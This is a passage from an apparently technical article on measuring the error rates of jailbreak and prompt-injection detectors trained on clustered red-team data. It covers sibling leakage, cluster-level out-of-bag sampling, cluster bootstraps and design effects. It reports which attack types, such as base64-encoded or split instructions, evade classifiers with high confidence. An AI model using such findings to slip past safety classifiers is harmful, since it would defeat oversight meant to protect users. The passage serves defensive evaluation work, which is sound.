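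The test set was smaller. Its published error rates are consistent with 666 jailbreaks and 5,721 other prompts, which could be an earlier or reduced version of the collection. If so, about four fifths of the test prompts would have been in the training data. A forest that got all of those right and missed 21.9% of the remaining jailbreaks would miss 4.4% overall, which matches the published rate. However, the second forest flagged 14.3% of the harmless prompts in JailbreakHub, and it should have flagged far fewer if it had trained on most of them. The size of the overlap is therefore uncertain, but the test didn't use a new source, because its prompts came from the same collection as the main training source.

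NVIDIA's current model card reports error rates on JailbreakHub identical to the paper's but lists different training data: 520 prompts from AdvBench, 1,306 from a public jailbreak dataset and 6,387 under the name Wildjailbreak. The Wildjailbreak entry consists of 666 jailbreaks and 5,721 harmless prompts, the same counts as in the JailbreakHub test. The entry may therefore describe the JailbreakHub prompts under another name, in which case the forest's best score would come from data it had trained on. Matching counts can't prove this, but comparing the texts would settle it.

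Other developers have the same problem because public datasets include data from one another. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) re-evaluates several widely used detectors of prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that an AI system reads) and directly measures the overlap between training and test data.

### Leaving out conversations and authors

Tests that hold out clusters within one source come closer to measuring new-cluster error, because the format and labelling rules stay the same. Nguyen and colleagues did this for the chatbot that plays a patient for medical students. Their random forest missed 9.5% of jailbreak attempts in five-fold cross-validation and 18.0% in the 11 held-out conversations. The other six classifiers they tried also missed a larger share in the held-out conversations.

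The held-out conversations contained only about 61 jailbreak attempts, of which the forest missed 11, so much of the increase could be due to chance. Much of it could also be due to the scoring models that supply the forest's inputs, because they had trained on the conversations used in cross-validation. When Nguyen and colleagues trained a forest on human ratings instead of these models' scores, it missed only 9.8% of the attempts in the held-out conversations.

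In 2019, Arango, Pérez and Poblete re-examined hate-speech classifiers with very high reported scores on a popular set of Twitter posts. A handful of users had written most of the hateful posts, and the scores fell sharply when the researchers kept each user's posts entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data. Red-team data are often similarly concentrated. Several of the large contests recorded who wrote each prompt, but published tests that leave out whole attackers are hard to find.

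### Leaving out types of attack

Two studies that left out whole types of attack reached very different results.

Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, fine-tuned BERT, a small language model, to detect jailbreaks. In random splits it missed 1.7% of them. The researchers then removed one type at a time from the training data and tested on that type:

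| Type left out | Jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|
| Playing a character | 4% |
| Behaving as a superior model | 0% |
| Entering an unrestricted "sudo mode" | 0% |
| Simulating a jailbroken model | 4% |
| Appealing to ethics | 8% |

The classifier did worst on ethical appeals, which the researchers consider the least similar to the other types. The next three types in the table, from superior models to simulated jailbreaks, are all attempts to give the model extra privileges, so removing one of them still left similar types in the training data.

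The test probably understates the effect of new attacks, because some jailbreaks that should have been left out may have stayed in the training data under another label. Hawkins and colleagues sorted most of the jailbreaks into types using classifiers, whose accuracy they report only as above 80%, and a prompt could belong to several types. Nearly all the jailbreaks came from a collection by Shen and colleagues. *Do Anything Now* (2024), the paper that introduced the collection, reports that it contains 131 "jailbreak communities". Leaving out whole communities would have been another way to separate related prompts. Hawkins and colleagues also tested Extra Trees, a close relative of the random forest, which missed 4.2% in random splits, but they did not test it on the left-out types.

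*Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* found a much larger drop. On a random split of 5,441 machine-generated prompts in 16 categories, a fine-tuned classifier reached 100% accuracy. A harder split removed three types of attack from training: text disguised with encodings such as base64, instructions split across two variables, and attacks in other languages. Accuracy fell to 75.5%, and the classifier caught only 18.2% of the encoded attacks.

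New wording affected the classifier much less than new types of attack did. The harder test used new documents, attack sentences and harmless instructions even for types of attack in the training data, but the classifier still caught every attack of the two trained types that appear in or after a document. Adding 24 examples of coded and split attacks to the training data raised accuracy from 66.7% to 96.5% on a test set built to measure this effect. The random split was misleading for this classifier mainly because it put every type of attack in the training data. A grouped test that defined clusters by wording alone would have missed most of the problem.

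### Why confidence scores don't reveal the misses

A higher error rate on new attacks might be acceptable if the classifier gave those attacks uncertain scores, because the operator could then send them to a human reviewer. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested whether this would work with three released prompt-injection detectors.

For each detector, Biswas picked the threshold that flagged 1% of the harmless prompts in one public dataset, then kept that threshold for data from other sources. The share of attacks missed ranged from 1% to 97%. Biswas also measured each detector's confidence that the attacks it missed were harmless, defined as 1 minus its estimated probability that the prompt was an attack. The average confidence was between 0.99 and 1.00 wherever there were at least ten misses.

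The low thresholds, which ranged from 0.004 to 0.028, guaranteed part of this result. A detector misses an attack only when p is below the threshold, so the average confidence on missed attacks could not have been lower than 0.972. But p was generally well below the threshold for these attacks, averaging from about 0.001 to 0.007. A reviewer who checked only the uncertain cases would therefore have found few of the missed attacks.

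The misses were just as confident on the dataset that Biswas used to set the thresholds, where the detectors missed 53% to 84% of attacks. New attacks therefore changed how often the detectors missed, but hardly changed their confidence in those misses. A forest's confidence is the share of its trees that vote "harmful", and this share won't necessarily be near the threshold for an unfamiliar attack. If all the trees learned the same shortcut from the same few templates, they will all make the same mistakes.

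One detector's false alarm rate also rose, from 1% on harmless prompts in the first dataset to 40% on harmless documents and 46% on harmless prompts containing words common in attacks. Biswas had earlier trained a classifier on embeddings using gradient boosting, which grows each tree to correct the errors of the ones before it. The classifier flagged almost every harmless document when tested on documents instead of short prompts. Biswas concluded that it was recognising the kind of text rather than the attack, and dropped it from the study. Developers of forests that use embeddings should check for the same failure.

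### How much of the gap is sibling leakage

The whole gap can't be attributed to siblings, because leaving out a dataset removes its topics, format and rules for what counts as harmful from the training data, along with its attackers and templates. Each of these changes can raise the error, and leave-one-dataset-out testing can't separate their effects.

Labelling rules clearly matter for BIPIA, the collection of attacks hidden in emails, tables and code. About 95% of its prompts in Fomin's pool are labelled "harmful", and the Llama probe classified only 63% of them correctly when BIPIA was left out of training. But Biswas removed many of BIPIA's attack categories because they contained ordinary instructions, such as a request to recommend a book, which a detector is arguably right to let through. Some of the probe's apparent errors may therefore be disagreements about what to block. Across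 the datasets with both labels, excluding BIPIA reduces Fomin's average accuracy gap between cross-validation and leave-one-dataset-out testing from 41.1 points to 12.5.

Some of the gap also comes from differences in the scale of the scores. On left-out data, the threshold with the highest F1 score ranged from 0.01 for some datasets to 0.73 for another. A classifier with a fixed threshold of 0.5 can therefore make many mistakes on a new source even if it still ranks most attacks above most harmless prompts. Differences in scale can also lower the AUC, because Fomin pooled scores from 17 separately trained probes. If one probe's scores are generally higher than another's, its harmless prompts can outrank the other's attacks, even if each probe ranks its own dataset perfectly.

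Attacks from a new source aren't always harder to detect. Biswas's three detectors missed 53% to 84% of attacks in the dataset used to set their thresholds, but only 1% to 14% in a different dataset of jailbreaks. A difference in error rates between two sources can reflect how difficult their attacks are, as well as how familiar the classifier is with them.

On the other hand, leaving out one dataset may not remove enough similar data from training. AdvBench and HarmBench both contain direct requests for harmful help, and their activations are similar. When Fomin left out one at a time, the probes classified about 71% of the two datasets' requests correctly. With both left out, this fell to 45%. The test on a single left-out dataset had relied on a similar dataset in the training data, just as an out-of-bag vote relies on a training prompt from the same cluster. Fomin therefore warns that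 leave-one-dataset-out testing understates the gap in deployment when the datasets share a method, and can err in either direction when they don't resemble real traffic.

To isolate sibling leakage, an evaluation must change only how the prompts are divided and keep the data, model and settings the same. In *Gate AI*, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) do this for a commercial detector. They run five-fold cross-validation once with prompts divided at random and once with near copies kept together, and call the difference in F1 the "leakage premium". They also keep the mix of harmful and harmless prompts similar in each fold, because an earlier version of their test had confused leakage with changes in that mix. They group texts that have most of their short character sequences in common, so the difference would not include leakage between loose paraphrases or between different attacks by the same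 person. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) groups prompts by origin, keeping every paraphrase and disguised version of a prompt on the same side of the split. It then tests disguised attacks and unfamiliar domains separately, so that a developer can tell these problems apart.

Tests within a single source suggest that the effect of sibling leakage alone is often smaller than the gaps between datasets. Hawkins and colleagues found that misses rose by at most about six points, and Nguyen and colleagues found 8.5 points, much of which probably came from the scoring models. But neither study separated the prompts by attacker, and both may have left related prompts in training. The published results can't be used to correct the out-of-bag error of a forest trained on prompts from a few prolific attackers, so a developer has to measure the gap on the forest's own data, with the clusters kept whole.

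## Sampling whole clusters to repair the estimate

A developer can estimate error on new clusters without a held-out test set by drawing whole clusters, instead of single prompts, for each tree. Each tree then trains on all of a cluster's prompts or none. For every prompt, some trees trained on nothing from its cluster, and only those trees vote on it.

### The algorithm

Suppose the n training prompts fall into J clusters.

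1. Draw J clusters at random with replacement.
2. Train a tree on every prompt in the drawn clusters. If a cluster came up twice, count its prompts twice.
3. Record which clusters never came up.
4. Repeat these steps for each tree.
5. Give each prompt the majority label of the trees whose draw missed its cluster.

The cluster-level out-of-bag error is the share of prompts that the out-of-bag vote labels wrongly. With five templates, for example, a tree might draw 1, 1, 3, 4 and 4. It would then train on every prompt from templates 1, 3 and 4, and vote on every prompt from templates 2 and 5.

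With J clusters, the probability that a tree's draw misses a given cluster is (1 − 1/J)ᴶ, which is 35% for ten clusters and approaches 36.8% as J grows. In a forest of 500 trees, about 184 therefore vote on each prompt, however large its cluster is. With the invented error rates from the previous sections, these votes have an average error of 20%, the same as a tree's error on new clusters.

If clusters are nested, the developer should draw the largest unit that will be new when the classifier is deployed. A developer about to hire new red-teamers should draw red-teamers, not sessions. One that wants to know about new campaigns should draw campaigns, but may have very few. With six campaigns, each tree would train on only about four of them on average.

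### Why this estimates new-cluster error

The argument is the same as for leave-one-out cross-validation, with clusters in place of prompts. With enough trees, the majority vote of the trees trained without the dragon template settles on the label that a whole forest trained without it would give. The *grf guide*, an introduction to a forest package for R, describes ordinary out-of-bag predictions as a "leave-one-out form of cross-fitting", and sampling whole clusters turns this into a leave-one-cluster-out form.

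The remaining assumption is that the clusters are exchangeable, meaning that any training cluster could just as well have been a new one. A left-out template is then as hard to classify, on average, as a new template. This assumption doesn't limit how similar the prompts within a cluster can be. Karpievitch and colleagues say that sampling whole subjects makes the error estimate unbiased even if the trees ignore the correlation within subjects.

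That claim is slightly too strong when there are few clusters. The bias that Janitza and Hornung measured in small, balanced datasets now depends on the number of clusters rather than prompts. If 5,000 prompts come from ten harmful templates and ten harmless ones, all of the same size, the votes can lean towards the wrong label as much as they would with twenty independent prompts. The remedy is again to stratify, by drawing the same share of the harmful clusters as of the harmless ones for every tree.

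### Why an ordinary forest cannot be repaired afterwards

Ignoring the votes of trees that trained on a sibling would not repair the estimate for an existing ordinary forest, because almost no trees would be left. In a training set of n prompts, an ordinary tree trains on none of the m prompts in a cluster with probability (1 − m/n)ⁿ, or about 1/eᵐ if n is much larger than m. For a cluster of ten and a forest of 500 trees, the expected number of usable trees is 500/e¹⁰, or about 0.02.

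| Prompts in the cluster | Usable trees in an ordinary forest of 500 | Trees needed for 100 usable ones |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 184 | 272 |
| 2 | 68 | 739 |
| 5 | 3.4 | about 15,000 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 2.2 million |
| 20 | 0.000001 | 49 billion |

The few prompts that still had usable votes would mostly come from the smallest clusters. Their error rate would be a poor estimate of the classifier's error on attacks from prolific red-teamers, who usually wrote most of the data.

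The developer therefore has to grow a new forest. This is usually cheap, because the embeddings can stay as they are.

### Whether the new forest is a worse classifier

The cluster-level error describes the forest grown by sampling whole clusters, so that forest is the one to release if it is accurate enough. In simulations by Karpievitch and colleagues, this kind of forest classified new subjects about as well as an ordinary forest. With only ten subjects, its performance also varied less across simulated datasets.

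The two forests differed slightly on real data, which consisted of 507 measurements from 38 people, 30 with cancer of the oesophagus and eight without. The researchers split the people 100 times into 26 for training and 12 for testing. Both forests usually classified all 12 test subjects correctly, but at the fifth percentile of the splits, the forest that sampled whole subjects got only ten right, while the ordinary forest still got all 12. The training data included only six healthy people, so some trees in the whole-subject forest probably had too few of them to learn from. A developer with very few clusters of one class could release an ordinary forest and use the cluster-level error of a forest that samples whole clusters as a rough, probably pessimistic, guide to the ordinary forest's performance.

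Karpievitch and colleagues also tried averaging each subject's measurements, which leaves one example per subject and so removes the siblings. With ten subjects and a low intra-cluster correlation, this lowered accuracy by nearly 15%. Averaging the embeddings of a template's prompts would similarly discard the differences between them, such as the one between the dragon's poison recipe and its bread recipe.

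### Software that samples clusters

Karpievitch and colleagues wrote a program, RF++, that follows the steps above and reports two error rates. The first is the share of individual samples that the forest misclassifies. The second is the share of subjects that get the wrong label when each subject's samples vote on a single label. The second rate makes sense for patients, who either have the disease or don't, but it is misleading for attacks, so a developer of a safety classifier needs the first. If a classifier catches 60 of a template's 100 prompts, the template as a whole gets the right label, although 40 attacks get through.

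The R package grf uses a different sampling rule. *Estimating Treatment Effects with Causal Forests* (Athey and Wager, 2019) describes it in an analysis of 10,391 students from 76 schools that aimed to predict accurately for new students from new schools. For each tree, grf draws some of the schools at random, then k random students from each of them. A student counts as out-of-bag only if their school was not drawn. If the school was drawn but the student was not, the tree does not train on that student or contribute to their out-of-bag prediction.

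The current version of the package works differently from the one in the article. According to release notes from its developers, grf-labs, version 1.0.0 removed the setting for k in November 2019. The package now uses every example from each drawn cluster by default. If users choose equalize.cluster.weights instead, each tree uses only as many random examples from each drawn cluster as the smallest cluster contains (Tibshirani, Athey and colleagues, 2026, *Generalized Random Forests*, manual for version 2.6.1). With red-team data, this can leave each tree with too few examples. If there are fifty templates and one has a single prompt, each tree draws 25 templates and takes one prompt from each, so it trains on only 25 prompts.

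Two other defaults matter when there are few clusters. According to the grf-labs guide, each tree uses half of the clusters, and the package then halves this sample again, using one part to choose the tree's splits and the other to fill its leaves. With fifty templates, each tree would use only about 12 to choose its splits. The guide warns that the second halving can hurt performance on very small datasets, and users can turn it off. The package's classification forest, probability_forest, estimates the probability of each label, so the developer has to apply a threshold before counting errors.

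The RFcluster function in the R package gamclass trains on random samples of the prompts in some clusters and predicts the prompts in the others. Maindonald writes in *Random forests estimate of predictive accuracy for clustered data* that the function works "clumsily and inefficiently". It divides the data into 15 parts by default, and its documentation calls the result a cross-validation estimate. It therefore seems closer to grouped cross-validation than to a single forest whose trees each draw their own clusters.

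Other packages let the developer decide which prompts each tree trains on. The package ranger accepts a list that gives, for each tree, the number of times each example is in-bag (R Documentation, *Ranger*). The developer can sample clusters for each tree and give every prompt the number of times its cluster was drawn. The package's usual out-of-bag error is then the cluster-level error. Ishwaran and Kogalur (2026), in *Fast Unified Random Forests for Survival, Regression, and Classification (RF-SRC)*, document a similar option that takes a table with a row for each example and a column for each tree.

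This method requires every prompt in a drawn cluster to have a count of at least one. Suppose a developer copies Athey and Wager's rule and takes only 20 of the 100 dragon prompts for a tree. The other 80 have a count of zero, so the package treats them as out-of-bag and lets the tree vote on them. Because the tree was trained on 20 prompts from the same cluster, the bias would return without any warning.

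| Software | Prompts each tree trains on | Trees that vote on a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| RF++ | all prompts in the drawn clusters | those that missed its cluster |
| grf, default | all prompts in half of the clusters | those that missed its cluster |
| grf, equalised | an equal number from each drawn cluster | those that missed its cluster |
| RFcluster | a random sample of the prompts in some clusters | those grown without its cluster |
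| ranger and randomForestSRC | whatever the developer specifies | those in which the prompt's own count is zero |

The random forest in scikit-learn, a Python library, draws single rows rather than whole clusters, judging by NeuroData's *Source code for sktree._lib.sklearn.ensemble._forest*, which is based on it. A developer can write a short Python loop instead. Each pass draws clusters, trains one decision tree on their prompts, and adds the tree's votes to a running count for each prompt in the clusters that were not drawn. The tree must still consider only a random subset of the embedding's numbers at each split, or the result will be bagged trees instead of a random forest. The saved trees together form the classifier to release.

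### Weighting by prompt or by attacker

Like the ordinary out-of-bag error, the cluster-level error defined above counts every prompt equally. The alternative is to calculate an error rate for each attacker and average those rates. Let nⱼ be the number of prompts by attacker j, and let eⱼ be the share of them with a wrong cluster-level label. Then

error with equal weight per prompt = (1/n) × Σ nⱼeⱼ

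error with equal weight per attacker = (1/J) × Σ eⱼ

where both sums run over all J attackers. For a false negative rate, nⱼ and eⱼ cover only harmful prompts, and J counts only the attackers who wrote any.

Suppose two attackers, Dina and Eli, wrote all the harmful prompts. Dina wrote 900, and the classifier misses 45 of them (5%). Eli wrote 100, and the classifier also misses 45 of them (45%). Weighting each prompt equally gives a false negative rate of 90/1,000, or 9%. Weighting each attacker equally gives the average of 5% and 45%, or 25%.

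Both figures are correct, but they answer different questions. The first is the share of attacks that would get through if future attackers were as uneven in their output as Dina and Eli. The second is the chance that a random attack by a randomly chosen attacker would get through. The gap between them depends on whether the attackers who write more are easier or harder to catch:

error per prompt − error per attacker = covariance of nⱼ and eⱼ / average of nⱼ

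Here, dividing the covariance (−80) by the average number of prompts (500) gives −16 percentage points. If prolific attackers were as hard to catch as everyone else, the covariance would be zero and the choice of weights would not change the average.

Whether to weight prompts or attackers equally depends on why some attackers wrote more. In Mulla and colleagues' data, one user made 18% of all attempts. If real attackers also run scripts, the volume is part of the threat, and each prompt should count equally. But if someone wrote thousands of prompts because a contest paid for each success, that volume won't necessarily recur, and weighting attackers equally makes more sense. A developer who expects particular volumes can use those as the weights.

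Giving each cluster equal weight is safer when the clusters are people or teams than when a program has found them. For example, one method that Abdelnabi and colleagues applied to the LLMail-Inject emails found 198 groups and left 92,615 prompts ungrouped. If each ungrouped prompt counted as its own cluster, those prompts would have 99.8% of the weight, and the 198 groups of similar attacks would hardly affect the estimate.

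The same choice arises in training. By default, grf gives every example equal weight, so large clusters have more influence on the trees. The manual illustrates the effect on an average with ten clusters of one member each, all with value 1, and ten clusters of 19 members each, all with value 0. The average is 0.05 with equal weight per member and 0.5 with equal weight per cluster. A developer can train with one weighting and measure the error with the other, as long as both choices are deliberate.

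### When one attacker wrote much of the data

Trees that leave out a very large cluster train on much less data. Suppose one attacker wrote 5,000 of 10,000 prompts and fifty others wrote 100 each. Trees that draw the large attacker train on about 8,200 different prompts, while trees that miss the attacker train on about 3,200. Only the trees that miss the attacker vote on that attacker's prompts. If every prompt has equal weight, half of the error estimate therefore comes from trees with far less training data than most of the forest, so the estimate will probably be too high.

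The mix of labels can change too. If the large attacker wrote most of the harmful prompts, the trees that vote on those prompts trained mainly on harmless ones and will tend to label everything harmless. The estimated false negative rate could then be very high even if the released classifier would catch most attacks by a new attacker. Drawing harmful and harmless clusters separately doesn't solve this, because one cluster still contains most of the harmful prompts.

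Drawing clusters with replacement adds a further distortion. In about 26% of the trees, the large attacker appears at least twice, so each of its 5,000 prompts counts at least double. Drawing without replacement avoids this.

Taking at most k prompts from each drawn attacker removes most of the difference in training-set size between trees. With a limit of 100, trees that don't draw the large attacker would train on about as many prompts as trees that do. Different trees would sample different prompts from that attacker, so a large forest would still use nearly all of them. The limit also reduces the large attacker's influence on the classifier, which may help if the classifier is meant to catch other attackers.

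How much this matters varies between datasets. In Ganguli and colleagues' study, the 50 most active workers each wrote 1.6% of the attacks on average, so leaving out one of them would barely change the training data. Leaving out the most active user in Mulla and colleagues' data would change it more. The developer could report the error on that user's prompts separately, alongside the error on everyone else's.

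### When attackers and templates cross

Drawing whole attackers still leaves some siblings in training if several attackers used the same template, as Ben and Chloe did with the simulation template.

This is a problem only if future attacks won't have such siblings in the training data. New attackers often borrow templates already in circulation, so some of their prompts will resemble training prompts. If they borrow about as often as past attackers did, sampling by attacker alone gives a fair estimate of the error. The estimate will be too low for new attackers who use new templates.

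Merging all linked prompts into one cluster removes a prompt's siblings from the training data of the trees that vote on it, but can also remove nearly everything else. If popular templates connect 80% of the prompts in a contest, the trees that vote on those prompts can train on at most the other 20%. If every prompt is connected, there is only one cluster, so every tree trains on it and none can vote.

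The developer can instead draw attackers and templates separately. For each tree, the algorithm draws as many attackers as there are in the data, with replacement, and does the same for templates. The tree trains on a prompt only if its attacker and its template both came up. Each draw includes a given attacker or template with probability 1 − 1/e, or 63.2%, and misses it with probability 1/e, or 36.8%. Since the two draws are independent, the probabilities multiply:

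| | Template drawn | Template missed |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker drawn | 40% of trees: train on the prompt | 23%: known attacker, new template |
| Attacker missed | 23%: new attacker, known template | 13.5%: new attacker, new template |

The average tree therefore trains on 0.632², or about 40%, of the prompts, compared with 63% when the algorithm draws one kind of cluster. For any given prompt, only 0.368², or 13.5%, of the trees have trained on no prompts from its attacker or its template. In a forest of 500 trees, each prompt therefore gets about 68 out-of-bag votes instead of 184.

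The trees in the other two cells don't train on the prompt either, and their votes can be used to measure different kinds of error. Trees that missed Ben but drew both Chloe and the simulation template show how well the classifier handles a known template used by a new attacker. Ana's dragon prompts can't be used this way because nobody else used that template, so trees that missed Ana never trained on it.

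Statisticians use the same two-way draw, called the pigeonhole bootstrap, to measure the uncertainty of averages over crossed data. For a forest, its main cost is that each tree has less to learn from. Drawing larger shares without replacement reduces that cost but requires more trees. If each tree uses a share f of the attackers and the same share of the templates, it trains on about f² of the prompts, and a share (1 − f)² of the trees can vote on each prompt:

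| Share of attackers and templates drawn | Prompts each tree trains on | Trees that can vote on a prompt | Trees needed for 100 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 400 |
| 63.2% | 40% | 13.5% | about 740 |
| 80% | 64% | 4% | 2,500 |
| 90% | 81% | 1% | 10,000 |

Training 2,500 trees on a few thousand embedded prompts takes little computation, so 80% is a reasonable starting point. Adding a third grouping, such as the attacker's goal, makes the trade-off much worse. With three separate bootstrap draws, each tree would train on about 25% of the prompts, and only 5% of the trees could vote on each prompt. It is usually better to use only the two groupings whose clusters are most likely to be new in deployment.

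### Clustered random forests

A forest can also use the clusters to make better predictions. In *Clustered random forests with correlated data for optimal estimation and inference*, Young and Bühlmann (2026) draw whole clusters for each tree and use a weighted average in each leaf. A leaf in an ordinary regression tree predicts the unweighted average of its training outcomes, so a template that supplied ninety of the hundred prompts in a leaf largely determines the prediction. The weighted average gives less weight to prompts from the same template because they partly repeat one another.

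One of their weighting schemes assumes that every pair of siblings has the same correlation, ρ. If all m prompts of a cluster land in the same leaf, their combined weight is proportional to

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

When ρ is 0, ten siblings count as ten prompts. When ρ is 0.5, they count as 1.8, and a hundred siblings count as only 2.0. As ρ approaches 1, every cluster counts as one prompt. The scheme therefore ranges from equal weight per prompt to equal weight per cluster, and the algorithm sets the point in that range by estimating the correlation ρ from the data. It divides the clusters for each tree into three separate sets: one to choose the splits, one to estimate ρ and one to fill the leaves.

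The best weights depend on where the forest will be used. Young and Bühlmann prove that when weights chosen for one population of inputs are used on another, the variance of the predictions can exceed the lowest achievable variance by any factor. Ordinary cross-validation doesn't prevent this, because it chooses weights that suit the training population. Their method can instead adjust the weights to an unlabelled sample of the new inputs, which a developer could in principle take from real traffic.

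The method is designed more for making predictions and giving confidence intervals for them than for estimating error rates. A developer who used it would still have to apply the cluster-level voting rule, and a cluster would count as missed only if it was in none of a tree's three sets. The theory also fits red-team data poorly. It requires siblings' labels to vary somewhat in ways their inputs don't explain, but in most attack templates every prompt is harmful. It also assumes that clusters are independent, which isn't true when attackers share templates. The R package corrRF makes the method easy to try, and a developer can test whether it improves a safety classifier by comparing the method's cluster-level error with that of a simpler forest.

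## How precise the estimate is with few attackers and templates

Sampling whole clusters removes most of the bias from the out-of-bag error as an estimate of new-cluster error, so the estimate is closer to the truth on average over many datasets collected in the same way. It can still be imprecise, meaning that it can vary a lot from one such dataset to the next. Suppose one attacker in ten knows a trick that the classifier always misses, and a company hires ten red-teamers. About 35% of such groups (0.9¹⁰) will include nobody who knows the trick, and the error estimated from their prompts will be too low. Growing more trees or collecting more prompts from the same ten people won't fix this.

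### The design effect

Score each harmful prompt 1 if the classifier misses it and 0 if it doesn't, so that the average score is the false negative rate. Let σ² be the variance of one score and ρ the intra-cluster correlation of the scores. With n prompts in clusters of m, the variance of the average is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by n². There are n variances of σ². Each prompt also has m − 1 siblings, which adds n(m − 1) covariances of ρσ². Prompts from different clusters add nothing. Therefore

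variance of the average = (σ²/n) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The first factor is the variance for independent prompts, and the second is the design effect. Statisticians first used the design effect for surveys that interview several people in each neighbourhood. Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent prompts that would be equally informative. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same formula to text classifiers tested on several texts by each author.

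For 10,000 harmful prompts in clusters of 50, with a within-cluster correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.3 = 15.7, so the effective sample size is about 637. If the false negative rate is 5%, a 95% interval that treats the prompts as independent extends 0.4 percentage points either side. The correct interval is √15.7, or about 4, times as wide and extends 1.7 points either side.

Collecting more prompts from each attacker adds little precision. If the same 200 attackers wrote 500 prompts each instead of 50, the total would rise to 100,000 but the effective sample size would rise only to 664. The effective sample size can never exceed the number of clusters divided by ρ, which is 667 here. Asking 400 attackers for 25 prompts each would keep the total at 10,000 and raise the effective sample size to about 1,220.

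A correlation of 0.3 is a guess for red-team prompts, but evaluations of language models have produced similar values. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) compares standard errors (the square root of the variance above) calculated with and without allowing for clusters. On MGSM, which asks the same maths questions in several languages, allowing for clusters made the standard error 1.88 times as large. With ten versions of each question, that implies a correlation of about 0.28. The ratio was 3.05 on one reading test with many questions per passage, but only 1.10 on another. *Who Gets Named* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.258 among the 20 answers to each prompt, which reduced its 2,400 answers to an effective sample size of 407.

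Attackers also differ in skill. Ganguli and colleagues fitted a statistical model to their workers' results and found that some workers were much better than others at drawing out harmful replies. A classifier's misses are therefore likely to cluster by attacker too.

Developers should estimate the correlation between errors in the same cluster separately for harmful and harmless prompts. Suppose a classifier misses 20% of harmful prompts and flags 1% of harmless ones, and every cluster has a single label. Pooling the two classes would make errors in the same cluster look correlated even if they were independent within each class. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) gives the same warning about language models that grade answers.

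### The effective number of attackers

When clusters differ in size, m in the design effect becomes Σnⱼ²/Σnⱼ, where nⱼ is the number of prompts in cluster j. This is the average size of the cluster that a random prompt belongs to, and large clusters dominate it. Another way to express the same thing is the effective number of clusters:

effective number = 1 / Σsⱼ²

where sⱼ is cluster j's share of all prompts. If 100 attackers wrote equal shares, the effective number is 100. If siblings' scores are perfectly correlated, it equals the effective sample size.

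In the 2022 data, about 50 of the 324 workers wrote about 80% of the attacks. The sum of squares is smallest if those 50 wrote equal amounts (1.6% each) and the other 274 also wrote equal amounts (0.073% each):

50 × 0.016² + 274 × 0.00073² = 0.0128 + 0.00015 = 0.01295

The effective number is then 1/0.01295, or about 77. Any inequality within the two groups would lower it. With a correlation of 0.1, the 38,961 attacks would be equivalent to at most about 760 independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, they would be equivalent to at most about 260.

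| Data | People | Known concentration | Effective number, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ganguli and colleagues | 324 | 50 people wrote 80% | 77 |
| Dziemian and colleagues | 464 | 50 people made 88% | 64 |
| Mulla and colleagues | 1,674 | one person made 18% | 32 |
| Invented example from the previous section | 51 | one person wrote half | 3.9 |

These figures apply when every prompt has equal weight. Giving every attacker equal weight raises the effective number of attackers to the actual number, but it changes which error the developer is estimating, and attackers who wrote only one or two prompts add a lot of noise.

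### A standard error from cluster totals

A developer can calculate the standard error without estimating ρ. Let p be the overall false negative rate. For each of the J clusters, subtract the expected number of misses, p × nⱼ, from the actual number. Call the difference rⱼ. Then

standard error = (1/n) × √(J/(J − 1) × Σrⱼ²)

If the classifier tends to miss siblings together, the differences are large and so is the standard error. Apart from the small correction J/(J − 1), this is the clustered standard error that Miller recommends for AI evaluations.

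In the earlier example, a classifier misses 0, 1, 3 and 8 prompts from four templates of ten prompts each. The overall miss rate is 30%, so the expected number of misses is three per template, and the differences from it are −3, −2, 0 and 5. Their squares add up to 38, which gives a standard error of 17.8 percentage points, compared with 7.2 from the formula for independent prompts.

A 95% interval normally extends 1.96 standard errors either side. With few clusters the standard error is uncertain, so the usual remedy is to use a larger multiplier from the t distribution with J − 1 degrees of freedom. For four clusters the multiplier is 3.18 and the interval is 30% plus or minus 57 points, which means that forty prompts from four templates provide almost no information about a fifth template.

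If every attacker has equal weight, the formula is simpler. Athey and Wager use it for schools:

standard error = √(Σ(eⱼ − ē)² / (J(J − 1)))

where eⱼ is the error rate for attacker j and ē is the average of those rates.

The choice of cluster matters here as much as it does for bias. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, a guide for economists, warn that clusters that are too small make intervals too narrow, and that this gets worse as clusters grow. Clusters that are too broad waste information and leave too few of them. One rule of thumb they describe is to try each level, such as session, attacker and campaign, and keep the largest standard error. When attackers and templates cross, the developer can calculate the squared standard error three times and combine the results:

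by attacker + by template − by attacker-template combination

The subtraction avoids counting twice the prompts that share both.

The difference between two classifiers' error rates can be estimated more precisely than either rate, because both classifiers face the same attackers. Suppose two forests each have a standard error of 1.5 points, and their estimates have a correlation of 0.8. Treating the estimates as unrelated gives a standard error of 2.1 points for the difference. Miller recommends calculating the difference on each prompt and then computing a clustered standard error from those differences, which here would be about 0.9 points.

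### The cluster bootstrap

The cluster bootstrap finds an interval by simulation:

1. List the J clusters, with the stored out-of-bag labels of all their prompts.
2. Draw J clusters at random with replacement. If a cluster comes up twice, count its prompts twice.
3. Calculate the false negative rate on the prompts drawn.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 10,000 times.
5. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results as the 95% interval.

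This takes seconds because the forest stays the same. It also works for measures that aren't simple averages, such as F1 scores. The Python library *evalci* (2026) includes a version for language model evaluations.

Drawing single prompts in step 2 would probably make the interval too narrow. In *Who Gets Named*, a bootstrap that drew single answers gave intervals about a third too narrow. Tests of safety classifiers still use this method. Biswas, for example, calculated intervals for the three prompt-injection detectors by resampling single attacks 1,000 times. Those intervals are probably too narrow wherever the attacks share templates.

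### When these intervals fail

Both methods give intervals that are too narrow when there are few clusters. The bootstrap resamples only the attackers in the data, so an attack technique that none of the ten red-teamers knows will not appear in any resample.

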